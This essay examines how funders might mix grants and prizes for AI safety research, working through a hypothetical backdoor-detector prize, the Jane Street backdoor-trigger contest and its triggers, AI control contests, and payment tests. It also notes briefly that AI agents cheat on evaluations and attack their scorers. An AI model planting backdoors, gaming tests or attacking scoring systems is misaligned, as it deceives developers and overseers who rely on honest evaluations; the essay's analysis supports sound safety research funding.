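# Combining contests and grants to fund AI safety research

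## What prizes and grants each do, and the ways to combine them

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing harm, whether through flaws in the system or through misuse. Much of this work earns no revenue, so governments, foundations and AI companies pay for it, and they have two basic ways of doing so. A grant is money that a funder pays before or during research, whatever the research yields. A prize is money that a funder promises in advance and pays only for a result that passes a stated measurement or judgement, called the payment test. Economists call grants "push" funding because they subsidise what goes into research, and prizes "pull" funding because they reward what comes out, as Williams explains in *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the economic literature. In a hybrid design, the funder pays partly for work and partly for checked results.

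The economists Azoulay and Li define research grants as "upfront payments for the delivery of incompletely specified and non-contractable R&D output" (quoted in Myers and Tham, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, 2023). This means the funder cannot write down beforehand exactly what it is buying, which it must do to offer a prize.

Some prizes, such as the Nobel Prizes, honour discoveries that nobody specified in advance. Williams calls these "blue-sky" prizes. Targeted or inducement prizes name a problem first and invite people to solve it, as the British government did in 1714 when it offered money for a method of measuring longitude. An annual award for the best safety paper is closer to a blue-sky prize. It may encourage people to write good papers, but it gives a funder little say over what they write about. A funder who wants a particular thing that does not exist yet needs an inducement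 prize.

### One task, paid for by grant and by prize

Suppose a foundation with $5 million wants a backdoor detector. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into an AI model. The model acts normally until a trigger, perhaps a phrase or a date, appears in its input, and then does something else, such as writing insecure code. The detector should take a model that nobody has examined and report whether it contains a backdoor.

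A grant for this would be ordinary. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed tests with planted backdoors among its favoured topics and set aside about $40 million across 21 research areas. Applicants sent 300 words, the strong ones followed with a plan and a budget, and the funder aimed to decide within about two months on grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Our imaginary foundation could copy this procedure, but it would have to choose between, say, a group that studies the internal workings of models and a security team that tests them with large numbers of inputs, before either has detected anything.

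Grant competitions also require applicants to put effort into proposals. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018), a mathematical study, concludes that when a funder can support only a small share of applicants, this effort begins to approach the value of the projects. According to this analysis, rewarding finished science wastes less effort because researchers spend it on science rather than on proposals.

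After awarding a grant, the foundation cannot easily see how hard the team is working. Rietzke (2015), in *Push or Pull?*, models a funder who can verify some inputs, such as equipment, but not the researcher's time and energy, and who does not know the researcher's ability either. The foundation can check the computing bill, but it is much harder to find out whether the team's best people spent the year on backdoors or on something they found more interesting. Reputation helps, because researchers who fail to deliver lose later grants, according to an argument by Maurer and Scotchmer that Rietzke cites. Adjusting the terms of the grant seems to help less. Myers and Tham asked American professors how hypothetical grants of varying size and length would change their research. Realistic changes, of 15 to 30%, shifted the probability that they would choose a given strategy by only one or two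 percentage points. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that a grant funder's main decision is whom to fund.

A prize spares the foundation that decision. The foundation announces that it will pay for a detector that finds, for instance, 90% of the backdoors in a set of models that entrants have never seen, with few false alarms. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) notes that the funder pays only for success and need not estimate the cost of the research or prescribe a method. Challenge Works runs prizes for a living, and "only for success" leaves out the judges and the test models, which the foundation pays for even if everybody fails. The main point still holds, and the security team, the interpretability group and people the foundation has never heard of can all enter.

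In a contest, teams pay for their own attempts. If five equally able teams each need $1 million to make an attempt, and exactly one will win, the prize must be at least $5 million for teams to break even on average. Even then, a university group without savings cannot enter. Delaney adds in *AI safety prizes* that people who could finance themselves may be too risk-averse to do so. The essay *pulling on ai safety with money* proposes making prizes so large that investors would fund promising contestants in return for a share of the winnings. That might work with billions of dollars, but investors seem unlikely to do this for a $5 million prize.

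Teams in a contest also duplicate each other's work. All five teams will probably begin by building a practice collection of backdoored models, and none has a reason to share it or to tell rivals which approaches failed. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results, which the winners would have to publish.

A prize also needs a test that everyone accepts before starting work. *pulling on ai safety with money* describes a contest run by XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large public prizes, in which the organisers changed the rules midway, many teams left, and the judges withheld the grand prize although several teams had met the objective criteria. For much of safety research, nobody yet knows how to write a test reliable enough to award money on. Backdoors are among the easier cases, because whoever plants one knows the answer. Delaney mentions a competition of about $50,000, run by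 the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to work out the hidden trigger in a backdoored model. Those entrants knew the model had a backdoor, but a detector has to work on models that may not have one.

### Five ways to combine them

Each hybrid design shifts part of the risk or part of the judging. The sums below are invented but fit the foundation's $5 million.

In a funded contest, some or all entrants receive money to take part before anyone knows the results. The foundation might choose six teams from their proposals, pay each $300,000, and run all six detectors on the same hidden models. It would then keep the best three, a step known as down-selection, pay each of them another $600,000, and leave $1.4 million for the winner. Teams without much money can now compete, and the foundation only has to include the right team among the six. However, teams still duplicate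 each other's work, and the foundation now pays for that duplication.

A milestone grant pays one team in instalments, and the funder releases each one when the team shows that it has completed an agreed step. The steps might be to build a collection of backdoored models, then a detector that works on small models, then one that works on a large model. A team that idles loses the next instalment. As with an ordinary grant, the funder has to pick one team in advance, and it also has to commit to a guess about which steps will lead to a working detector.

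With a follow-on grant, the contest comes first. The foundation runs an open contest with a modest purse, perhaps $200,000, and then gives the best performers grants for further work. The contest replaces the proposals in an ordinary grant round and provides better evidence, since a team that has found hidden backdoors has shown more than a team that has described how it would. The money that follows is an ordinary grant, so the foundation bears the loss if a good contestant turns out to be poor at building lasting tools.

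Winning code may also sit unused on a researcher's machine. A funder can therefore pay to get a winning result used, with part of the money covering engineering and documentation and the rest due when, say, three AI developers have run the detector on their new models for six months. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, observe that prizes have typically bought demonstrations rather than products that work at scale, and they propose making rewards depend on a market test. Williams describes a case from 1992, when American electric utilities offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specification in 1993, but most of the money depended on its selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short and Whirlpool never received the prize, so the utilities did not pay for a refrigerator that wasn't widely adopted.

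An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets a specification. For the detector, the foundation could sign a contract to add $8,000 to every $2,000 that a developer pays to have a model checked, for the first 500 checks, at a total cost of at most $4 million. The foundation would pay only if the detector met the specification and developers wanted it enough to spend their own $2,000. In return, the supplier would accept a cap on its later price or license the tool to others. The best-known AMC is for vaccines. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries. An AMC on its own is purely pull funding, a prize paid out with each sale. It is included among the hybrids because funders can combine it with grants, which pay for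 the early research while the promise to buy pays for production.

Any of these designs can include a holdback, which is part of the award that the funder keeps until the result passes a later check. For a detector, outsiders might spend six months trying to fool it as the check.

| Design | When the funder pays | What someone checks | Who checks | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
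| Grant | Before and during the work | The proposal and the team, and later a report | Funder's staff and reviewers | Funder |
| Prize | After a detector passes | Its score on hidden models | Judges or an outside tester | Teams, including good ones that lose |
| Funded contest | Before each round, with a prize at the end | Every team's detector, on the same models | Judges or an outside tester | Funder up to the stipends, teams beyond them |
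| Milestone grant | After each agreed step | Evidence that the step is complete | Programme manager or outside reviewer | Funder for completed steps, team for the one it misses |
| Follow-on grant | After the contest, before the further work | Contest score, then the plan | Judges, then funder's staff | Teams during the contest, funder afterwards |
| Payment for carrying a winning result into use | Partly before the engineering, partly after adoption | Whether developers really run the detector | The users, with an auditor | Funder for the first part, team for the rest |
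| AMC | On each sale of a qualifying detector | The specification, and buyers' willingness to pay | A technical committee, then the buyers | Developer of the tool |

In every row of the table, someone bears the cost of failure. A team or company that bears more of the risk will want a larger reward, and deciding how much to pay upfront and how much on success is a separate economic problem.

### How funders pay for safety research now

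AI safety funders mostly give grants. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, which compiles best guesses from public information and uses slightly different criteria for what counts, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total from the eleven funders it covers.

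Much of this money goes to people the funder already knows, which is one way to deal with being unable to observe how hard grantees work. The research organisation Epoch AI, for example, received a renewal of $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four years. Judging people takes staff time, which Coefficient Giving names as the main limit on its impact, even though a typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the investigator. With a prize, that work would shift from choosing teams to writing and running tests.

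The British government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund that also draws on companies and charities. The fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, reports over £27 million for more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 60 of more than 800 applications succeeded, or about 7%, a rate at which the contest models predict waste. The institute limited the waste by asking only 101 applicants for full proposals. It had planned another round for the summer, but now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

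The Alignment Project is already something of a hybrid. Under the rules in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, teams receive their money monthly in arrears, subject to milestone reports, and the institute reviews a final report against the agreed outcomes. It is a milestone grant, but a mild one, because payment depends on reporting and the guidance sets no score that a tool must reach. Despite its name, the institute's Challenge Fund works the same way, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 and no contest between finished results.

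Prizes are small compared with the sums above. *pulling on ai safety with money* says the "vast majority" of philanthropic money goes to push funding. It gives no count to support this impression, but the sums above make it easy to believe. Prizes are also comparatively small outside AI safety. Williams cites a 2009 McKinsey estimate of $1 billion to $2 billion for prizes of all kinds, while American universities alone spent $55 billion on research that year.

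### How often teams win inducement prizes, and how soon

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) proposes prizes of at least $1 million each for 18 AI goals. In support, it lists the outcomes of 18 earlier inducement prizes, 15 of them from XPRIZE. Twelve had been won, one ended in a partial award, two ended with no award, and three were still open at the time of writing. The 12 that were won took a median of three years from launch to award. The two that ended with no award ran longer, a genomics prize from 2006 to 2013 and Google's prize for a private Moon landing from 2007 to 2018.

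Twelve of the 15 finished prizes succeeded, which the authors acknowledge is a high rate. It is probably too high to use as a forecast, because they chose the examples themselves, and the US government alone has supported more than 1,300 such prizes. They also count Kaggle, a website with more than 300 machine-learning competitions in progress, as a single success dated one year after its start. Among the XPRIZEs alone, nine of the 12 finished contests paid out in full, and the median wait was four years. An award also doesn't prove that the prize caused the work. Showing that would require knowing what researchers would have done without the prize, and Williams found very few studies that had made progress on this question.

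For AI safety, the waiting time may matter more than the success rate. A backdoor detector that arrives four years after a prize is announced could be designed for models that nobody uses any more. Coefficient Giving is spending faster because it thinks AI could transform society within the next few years. Open Philanthropy expected projects in its 2025 call to last between six months and two years.

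## Deciding what can be tested and writing the test

A funder who wants to pay for results must be able to recognise them, and checking them should cost much less than producing them. Mathematics is the clearest case. A proof can take years to find, but a computer can check it quickly once somebody has written it in a formal language. Delaney contrasts this with policy work, where judging whether an idea is good is harder than coming up with it. If checking costs as much as the research, the funder in effect pays for the research again with every entry, and an ordinary grant is the better choice.

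### Which safety results a funder could check

In a 2026 post, Delaney considers how well a prize would suit each of the main areas of safety research and finds that compute verification fits best. Compute verification means building equipment that shows what the chips in a data centre are doing, so that, for example, one country could check that another is keeping an agreement on AI training. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has argued for refitting data centres so that they can run finished models but cannot train new ones. Engineers can specify such a device in detail, and Delaney suggests paying for a working prototype that meets targets for cost and quality. Someone would still have to test the prototype by trying to get round it, and that test is harder to specify.

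AI control researchers look for ways to limit the harm from a model that may be working against the people using it. In the test that Delaney sketches, the organisers train a strong model to misbehave, and entrants build a supervisor out of a weaker one. The supervisor has to flag the strong model's malicious actions with some minimum reliability, on a limited computing budget. This is easy to score, but a model deliberately trained to misbehave might act differently from one that came to misbehave in some other way.

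Some interpretability problems, such as finding hidden triggers, are also easy to check, but Delaney worries that the field changes direction quickly. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features, were once popular but have since declined. Large prizes often take years to win, so a prize for better sparse autoencoders could have paid for something few researchers still wanted.

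Delaney is pessimistic about contests for alignment science, the attempt to give models the right goals in the first place, because nobody can yet describe a solution in enough detail to write a technical test for it. A funder could offer billions of dollars for "solving alignment" and let a varied panel of researchers decide when that has happened, but progress will probably come in many small steps, and a single prize at the end would reward few of them. Policy work suits contests least, because people disagree about what a good policy project looks like.

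A reader of one proposal for very large safety prizes objected that many alignment problems have no robust metric, so a prize cannot work, and that where a good metric does exist, an AI system may already be able to improve the score by trial and error, so a prize is unnecessary. The proposal's author replied that AI systems do best when every small improvement raises the score, so prizes should go to problems with an explicit goal but no known method for reaching it. Formally verifying that a model has some desirable property might be one. This seems right for now, but the set of such problems will shrink as AI systems get better at research. Before offering a prize, a funder should at least check whether it could get the result by paying for a few weeks of computing.

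### The missing question

In 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, investigated whether to set up a contest offering tens of millions of dollars or more for solving alignment problems. The investigation is rough, since one self-described junior generalist did it in about 16 hours, but its main finding, that choosing the question was the bottleneck, has held up well. Alignment researchers did not agree on which problems mattered most, and many of the problems they cared about did not resemble the engineering tasks that have worked well for past prizes. The investigation cites an estimate that at most five people in the world were seriously comparing research agendas, which is necessary before committing $10 million to one of them.

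The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that has since collapsed, suggested a prize for reverse-engineering all of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. But it is unclear what would count as reverse-engineering 100% of a network.

Rethink Priorities proposed three checks for a prize question. Nearly all alignment researchers should accept it, the people meant to enter should respond well to it in a survey, and someone highly sceptical of such prizes should criticise the draft so that the organisers can revise it. Entrants should also know what a winning entry needs to do. Rethink Priorities gave "These five alignment researchers think your proposal will work" as an example of a criterion to avoid, because outsiders have no way to work towards it.

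A larger prize would not have made up for a bad question. The investigation gave a rough guess of 175,000 hours of research for a reasonably successful contest, or about $5,700 an hour with a $1 billion prize. It also described a $1 billion prize as unlikely to draw very different submissions from a $100 million one. Even a pilot would have been expensive, since the cheapest scenario assumed a $1 million prize and $10 million in operating costs.

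### Four kinds of payment test

Once a funder has a question, it can pay teams that reach a fixed threshold, rank highest on hidden data, beat other teams head to head, or convince a panel of experts.

A fixed threshold works well when one number captures most of a result's value and the funder knows what score is good enough. Konwinski (2024) promised $1 million for the first open-source AI to score above 90% on a new version of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems fix real problems from public software projects. Entrants know what score they need, and the funder keeps the $1 million if nobody reaches it. Teams usually game a threshold by reaching the number without achieving the result it is meant to measure. For example, if the foundation from the previous section plants all its backdoors with the same training recipe, a team can build a detector that recognises the recipe but misses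 backdoors that anyone else has planted.

When the test is small, lucky entries can also pass a threshold. Suppose the foundation requires a detector to find 90% of the backdoors, and tests it on 20 backdoored models. A detector that finds only 80% on average will pass, by finding at least 18 of the 20, about 21% of the time. One that finds 90% on average will fail about a third of the time. With 100 models, the weaker detector passes less than 1% of the time. The foundation can therefore make the test more accurate by making more test models, if it can afford them.

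Ranking entries on hidden data suits problems where nobody knows what is achievable. The best entry wins even if it is poor, so a sensible funder also sets a minimum score. Entrants can game a ranking if the hidden data has leaked into their training data, or by submitting repeatedly and using the scores to infer what it contains. Konwinski (2025) explains in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that he began collecting test problems only after closing the first round to its 616 teams, so nobody could have trained on them. A foundation testing detectors could similarly plant its backdoors after the deadline. It could also rerun the best entries itself. OpenAI reproduced every record-setting entry in a machine-learning contest it ran, according to its *What Parameter Golf taught us*.

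Head-to-head contests suit security, where the strength of a defence depends on who is attacking. The Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a university tournament on the safety of AI coding assistants, used this format. The ACTION Institute contrasts it with fixed benchmarks, which it says mostly test for isolated weaknesses. However, every score is relative, so a defender can rank first because the attackers were poor or because it prepared for the particular opponents it expected. A model that refuses every request is also very hard to attack, so the rules have to give points for usefulness. Some teams may also lose on purpose if the rules let them help each other that way.

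A panel of experts can judge work that can't be measured, such as a theoretical argument. This takes a lot of expert time, and Delaney points out that entrants who can guess what the judges like will optimise for looking good. Hiding entrants' names helps a little, but also asking for something checkable helps more. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, with a first prize of $1,000, told entrants that a model represented one of eight features in an unusual way and asked which one, a question with a right answer. Entrants then had to explain the representation and train a model with a more interesting one, using their own definition of "more interesting", which they had to defend.

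### A contest with an answer key

Jane Street's backdoor contest is a good example of a checkable safety task. Jane Street trained backdoors into three large language models, with a small fourth model as a warm-up, and asked people to find the triggers. It knew the triggers but, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, wasn't sure that finding them was possible. It promised the $50,000 to "the best attempts and write-ups", so it could pay people even if nobody succeeded. In the terms used above, this was a panel award in which the judges had an answer key.

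About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up trigger, which was the first 15 digits of pi. Three fully solved the first large model, whose backdoor was triggered by a grid of dots and letter Os in the prompt. The model treated the grid as a position in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, and computed the next position. Nobody identified the other two backdoors.

Funders may learn more from the contest's wrong answers than from its right ones. In March, Kruger announced in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026) that he had solved all three large models. He had logged more than 5,000 test prompts, analysed the models' weights on rented hardware and run controls, such as showing that "October 2025" set off a behaviour that other months did not. Another entrant congratulated him on completely solving the challenge. In May, Jane Street published the answers for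 the warm-up and the first large model, but did not disclose the other two triggers, which nobody had found. Kruger acknowledged in a correction under his original post that he had been wrong on all three. He had mistaken the models' ordinary tendency to play along with odd prompts for a backdoor. Other entrants also reported convincing odd behaviours that Jane Street had not planted. A panel without an answer key might well have paid for some of these findings.

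The answer key was also flawed. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, Jane Street said that the warm-up trigger was broader than intended and often fired when a prompt merely mentioned pi. This confused people who were on the right track. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, saladino93 describes finding that questions about pi produced the hidden output, then doubting the finding because so many different prompts worked. A contest that paid only for the exact 15 digits would have rejected an entrant who had found how the model behaved. The organisers could avoid this by accepting any entry whose prompts reliably produced the hidden output when similar prompts did not.

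Making the test cost much more than checking an answer. zxsimon writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the organisers apparently spent 20,000 hours of graphics-processor time training the backdoors, or nearly 7,000 hours per model. Our foundation would need 100 test models to make its threshold reliable. At an assumed $2 an hour, they would cost about $1.3 million, more than a quarter of its budget. Smaller models would cost much less, but the foundation would then be paying for a detector known to work only on small models.

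A later contest came closer to a detector's real task, in which some models are clean. Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offers seven similar models: one teaching example, five decoys and one with a live trigger. Someone guessing among the six unknown models would be right one time in six, so a fair test has to ask for the trigger as well. Before launch, Vulcora also published a cryptographic commitment, which reveals nothing about the answer at first but later lets anyone confirm that the organiser hasn't changed it.

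### A contest without an agreed pass mark

Feed the Next Billion, the XPRIZE contest that withheld its grand prize, is probably the best-documented recent case of a large prize going wrong because of its test, though it had nothing to do with AI. The $15 million contest for chicken breast or fish fillet substitutes began in December 2020, with three winners due to share $10 million. Six teams reached the final in July 2024, and in late September XPRIZE told them that nobody had won.

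*XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize* (AgFunderNews) reports that the finalists complained about the rules. The guidelines contained a list of pass/fail criteria and a scorecard. According to the finalists, any team that passed all the criteria would be scored, and the three highest scores would win. One finalist, who had asked to see the judges' comments, said that every team had passed every pass/fail category. Four of the six said publicly that nobody had told them of any further criteria. An industry source claimed that the judges had demanded 100% similarity to meat, when the guidelines asked only for products that "closely mimic" it.

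The organisers give a different account in XPRIZE's *UPDATE ON FTNB* (2024). They say the teams came close but the contest had set a high bar, which was to replicate all the sensory properties, structure, versatility and nutrition of the real thing with a smaller environmental footprint. Judges had "sole and absolute discretion to declare or not declare winners", and the documents had told teams that awards were not guaranteed. XPRIZE had also paid participating teams $3 million at the semifinal stage. Kantha Shelke, a food scientist and one of the judges, told AgFunderNews that no team had met the minimum scoring requirements, but a contestant replied that the public guidelines had no minimum.

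An outsider can't settle who was right about the food, but the finalists seem to have the better case on the narrower point. XPRIZE's statement does not give a minimum score either, and entrants can't do much with a minimum they haven't seen. The discretion clause probably protected XPRIZE legally, but two contestants said afterwards that they would not have entered had they known. The criteria also conflicted. Shelke noted that more salt improves the taste but harms the nutritional profile, and unless the rules specify how to weigh one against the other, the judges decide after seeing the entries. XPRIZE had drafted a bonus prize for the same contest with a test that would have been hard to dispute, which was to grow cells in a medium costing at most $10 per litre.

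Long before the final, several well-known companies had left over a rule change that gave the title sponsor 90 days to claim first refusal on entrants' future investment and licensing deals. A company trying to raise capital could hardly accept that. A funder has to keep those commercial terms fixed, as well as the test. Besides their expenses, some finalists were left with products that they had designed to match the judging criteria and could not sell.

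### How often a good test pays for bad work

Even with a clear and fairly accurate test, a funder can spend a good deal of money on unsound work. Suppose a contest receives 40 entries, of which 4 are sound, and the test passes 80% of sound entries and 5% of unsound ones. On average, it passes 3.2 sound entries (80% of 4) and 1.8 unsound ones (5% of 36). If the funder pays everyone who passes, 1.8 of every 5 payments, or 36%, go to unsound work.

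So many payments are wrong because unsound entries far outnumber sound ones. If 20 of the 40 entries were sound, the same test would misdirect only 6% of payments. A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, cuts wrong payments from 36% to about 3%. It also rejects more good work, since a sound entry must pass both checks.

| Situation | Sound entries paid | Unsound entries paid | Share of payments that are wrong | Sound entries rejected |
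|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 40 entries | 3.2 | 1.8 | 36% | 0.8 of 4 |
| Two independent tests | 2.56 | 0.09 | 3% | 1.44 of 4 |
| Two tests, but the second passes half of the unsound entries that got through the first | 2.56 | 0.9 | 26% | 1.44 of 4 |
| One test, 120 entries, still only 4 sound | 3.2 | 5.8 | 64% | 0.8 of 4 |

The third row shows the effect of running nearly the same test twice. If a detector has learned one recipe for planting backdoors, testing it on ten more models made with that recipe would not expose the problem, but testing it on models from a second team that plants backdoors in its own way might. The last row matters because AI coding agents have made contests easier to enter. OpenAI noticed this in its own contest, along with new difficulties in reviewing and scoring entries. If most of the extra entries are poor, the test has to become stricter to keep the error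 rate the same.

Penalising mistakes is another way to improve the odds. The AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in which AI systems found and repaired software flaws, penalised incorrect repairs. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, believes the penalty was a deciding factor in its result. In the example above, if a penalty or a deposit kept away half of the 36 unsound entries, the wrong share would fall from 36% to 22% without a second test. The funder would have to keep the penalty small to avoid deterring the small teams it wanted to attract.

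### When the test is faulty

The 80% and 5% are assumptions, and a real funder will not know its own figures unless it audits the test. Even popular benchmarks can be bad. SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 problems from SWE-bench, was for a long time the standard measure of AI coding ability. It scores a proposed fix by running automatic tests on the repaired program. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

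OpenAI chose those 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the rate for the whole set is surely lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which is already 16% of the benchmark. An honest entrant could hardly have won a prize for scoring 90% on it except by luck, while one that had memorised the expected answers could still have won. A second audit by OpenAI in 2026 found faults in SWE-bench Pro, another widely used coding benchmark. If tests that the whole industry relied on had such errors, a foundation should not expect to write one without errors on the first attempt. It can pay a few teams to attempt the test before launch, and have people check both failing and passing entries by hand.

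The funder also needs to set a rule for entries that cheat. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, found in June 2026 that a model's score can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose that in 100 attempts, a model succeeds honestly in 60, passes by cheating in 20 and fails in 20. Its score is 80% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure and 75% if the evaluator excludes those attempts. If the team needs 70% to get paid, it gets paid unless cheating counts as failure. AI agents have also attacked the systems that score them, so the funder should secure the scoring system.

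### Keeping money back until the result has lasted

Some claims cannot be settled by a deadline. A detector is robust if people who want to fool it keep failing, but a test can only show that the people hired to fool it failed in the weeks they had. If testers make 300 random attempts and none works, they can say with 95% confidence that such attempts succeed less than about 1% of the time. This is little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed after studying the published detector for three months and trying something the testers never thought of.

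Holding back part of the prize helps here. The foundation might pay 60% when a detector passes and the other 40% six months later, provided that outsiders have not fooled it more often than an agreed rate. Suppose each of the 5 entries that passed the single test above is eligible for $100,000, and six months of attacks expose two-thirds of the unsound entries and wrongly disqualify 5% of the sound ones. The share of the money going to unsound work then falls from 36% to about 30%. The gain is modest because the foundation has already paid out most of the money. Holding back 80% would lower the share to about 21%. The holdback may have a bigger effect by discouraging teams from entering work they know would fail the later attacks.

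Large holdbacks are hard on teams without savings, and delayed money is worth less to everyone. A reader of Delaney's post pointed out that someone who can double their money in a year will value £2 million next year no more than £1 million now. The team also has to trust that the money will be there, so Delaney's advice to run a prize through a reputable vehicle with a very low risk of bankruptcy matters even more here. The foundation could put the withheld part in escrow on the day it announces the winner.

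The contract has to specify who will carry out the attacks. If nobody has a reason to try, six months without a successful attack proves nothing, so the foundation should pay for attacks, for instance with a bounty for each one that works. Rivals would be eager to attack but also tempted to exaggerate their results, so someone neutral has to reproduce them. The contract should also specify which attacks count. For example, a team that built a detector for language models should not lose its money because the detector fails on an image generator.

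Another reader of Delaney's post went much further and proposed a prize for whoever most "made things go well" in a given year. Ten juries would judge each year's work, the first one year later and the last ten years later, and each would award $10 million. Ten years of work would therefore earn 100 awards totaling $1 billion. The juries would rely entirely on hindsight, so nobody would need to write a technical test. This suits work whose value takes years to show, but the prize could not pay researchers' salaries while they do the work.

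## Splitting the money between upfront support and reward

Even with a good payment test, a team has to pay its staff while it works towards passing. The funder can cover some of that cost with a grant and promise the rest of the money as a prize. The split affects which teams can start, which ones want to, and how hard they work. A model with a single team illustrates these effects.

### A team with $100,000 in savings

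The team has savings S, and the research costs C. The funder offers a grant G upfront and a prize R for a result that passes the test. The team passes with probability p if it works hard and a lower probability q if it coasts, which means spending the grant on a half-hearted attempt and keeping its own money. Assume for now that the team cares only about its average profit, that it cannot borrow, and that the test is always accurate.

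The offer has to meet three conditions:

- **The team can afford to start.** Its savings and the grant cover the cost: S + G ≥ C.
- **The team expects not to lose by entering.** Its average winnings are at least as large as the money it puts in: pR ≥ C − G.
- **The team prefers working to coasting.** Working raises its chance of winning by p − q but costs it C − G of its own money: (p − q)R ≥ C − G.

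If a coasting team has any chance of winning, the effort condition requires a larger prize than the entry condition does.

Suppose the foundation from the earlier sections, which wants a backdoor detector, finds a team that has $100,000. The research costs $400,000, and the team has a 25% chance of succeeding if it works hard and a 5% chance if it coasts.

With a prize alone, the team has a 25% chance of winning, so the prize must be $1.6 million for the team to break even on its $400,000 cost. The foundation's expected cost is also $400,000. The team has reason to work hard, because without a grant it is paid only if it wins. But it is $300,000 short of what it needs to start, and even a $10 million prize wouldn't close that gap, because the prize is paid only after the work is done.

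With a $300,000 grant, the team can start by adding $100,000 of its own. A $400,000 prize is too small to make the team work rather than coast. A 25% chance of winning it is worth $100,000, so a team that works would only break even on average, while a team that coasts would keep its savings and still have a 5% chance of the prize, worth $20,000. The foundation would then spend $320,000 on average for a 5% chance of a detector. With a $500,000 prize, working and coasting are equally good for the team, and any larger prize makes working the better choice. At $500,000, the expected cost if the team works is $300,000 plus 25% of the prize, or $425,000.

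| Offer | Team's average gain if it works | Team's average gain if it coasts | What the team does | Chance of a detector | Foundation's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 million prize only | $0 | Nothing to coast on | Cannot start | 0% | $0 |
| $300,000 grant only | −$100,000 | $0 | Coasts | 5% | $300,000 |
| $300,000 grant, $400,000 prize | $0 | $20,000 | Coasts | 5% | $320,000 |
| $300,000 grant, $500,000 prize | $25,000 | $25,000 | Works, if it breaks the tie that way | 25% | $425,000 |
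| $300,000 grant, $600,000 prize | $50,000 | $30,000 | Works | 25% | $450,000 |

The foundation could instead hope that an investor supplies the missing $300,000, but the investor would face the same risk of the team coasting. The team would need to keep $500,000 of any winnings to make effort worthwhile, and the investor, who collects only a quarter of the time, would need $1.2 million to break even. The prize would therefore have to be $1.7 million, at an expected cost of $425,000, the same as for the grant and prize together. If the investor wanted a 20% return, the expected cost would rise to $485,000, so a foundation that can afford to make the grant itself would save an expected $60,000.

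By this arithmetic, the foundation should pay nearly all of the $400,000 upfront, provided that a coasting team gains nothing from the grant itself. The team would then have almost no money of its own to save by coasting, so a tiny prize would keep it working. But a coasting team might spend part of the grant on research that it finds more interesting. If it could redirect half of the grant this way, and valued that money as highly as its own cash, a $300,000 grant would need a $1.25 million prize and cost $612,500 on average. A $400,000 grant would need a $1 million prize and cost $650,000. With these probabilities, larger grants save money only if the team can redirect less than a fifth of them, so the best split depends on how closely the foundation can check the spending.

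Some grantees misuse upfront funding rather than just coasting on it. *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (Sayed and Snyder, 2026) cites an American government attempt to develop a malaria vaccine, in which some of the $60 million of upfront funding was stolen or diverted.

### Why grants attract weak teams

Suppose a second, weaker team has only a 5% chance of building a detector, however hard it works. It would stay out of a contest with only a $1.6 million prize, because it would spend $400,000 on a chance worth $80,000. But it would take the $300,000 grant, make little effort, and expect another $25,000 on average from the $500,000 prize. If the foundation can't tell good teams from weak ones and funds two of each, it spends $1.2 million on grants and an average of $300,000 on prizes. It gets an average of 0.6 detectors, at $2.5 million each. If it funded only good teams, each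 detector would cost $1.7 million.

Sayed and Snyder analyse this problem with many firms, each of which privately knows its research cost and chance of success. The funder wants to reach a target probability of at least one success as cheaply as possible. A grant brings in every firm whose costs it covers, whatever the firm's chance of success. They find that the cheapest offer includes some prize money, except in boundary cases.

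To see why, suppose half of the firms have a 10% chance of success and half have a 50% chance. Slightly larger grants draw in both kinds equally, so the new entrants succeed 30% of the time on average. A small prize is worth five times as much to a firm with a 50% chance as to one with a 10% chance, so it draws in five times as many of the stronger firms, and the new entrants succeed 43% of the time.

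The cheapest offer may also include grants, depending on how costs vary between firms. If the funder has to choose between prizes and grants, prizes are cheaper when many firms could try and a modest chance of success is enough. Grants are cheaper when there are few firms and the funder needs most of them to take part, because even an enormous prize won't attract a firm that thinks it has almost no chance. For AI safety, this suggests more prize money for problems that thousands of machine-learning engineers could attempt, such as finding backdoors, and more grant money for problems that only a few groups have the skills to attempt.

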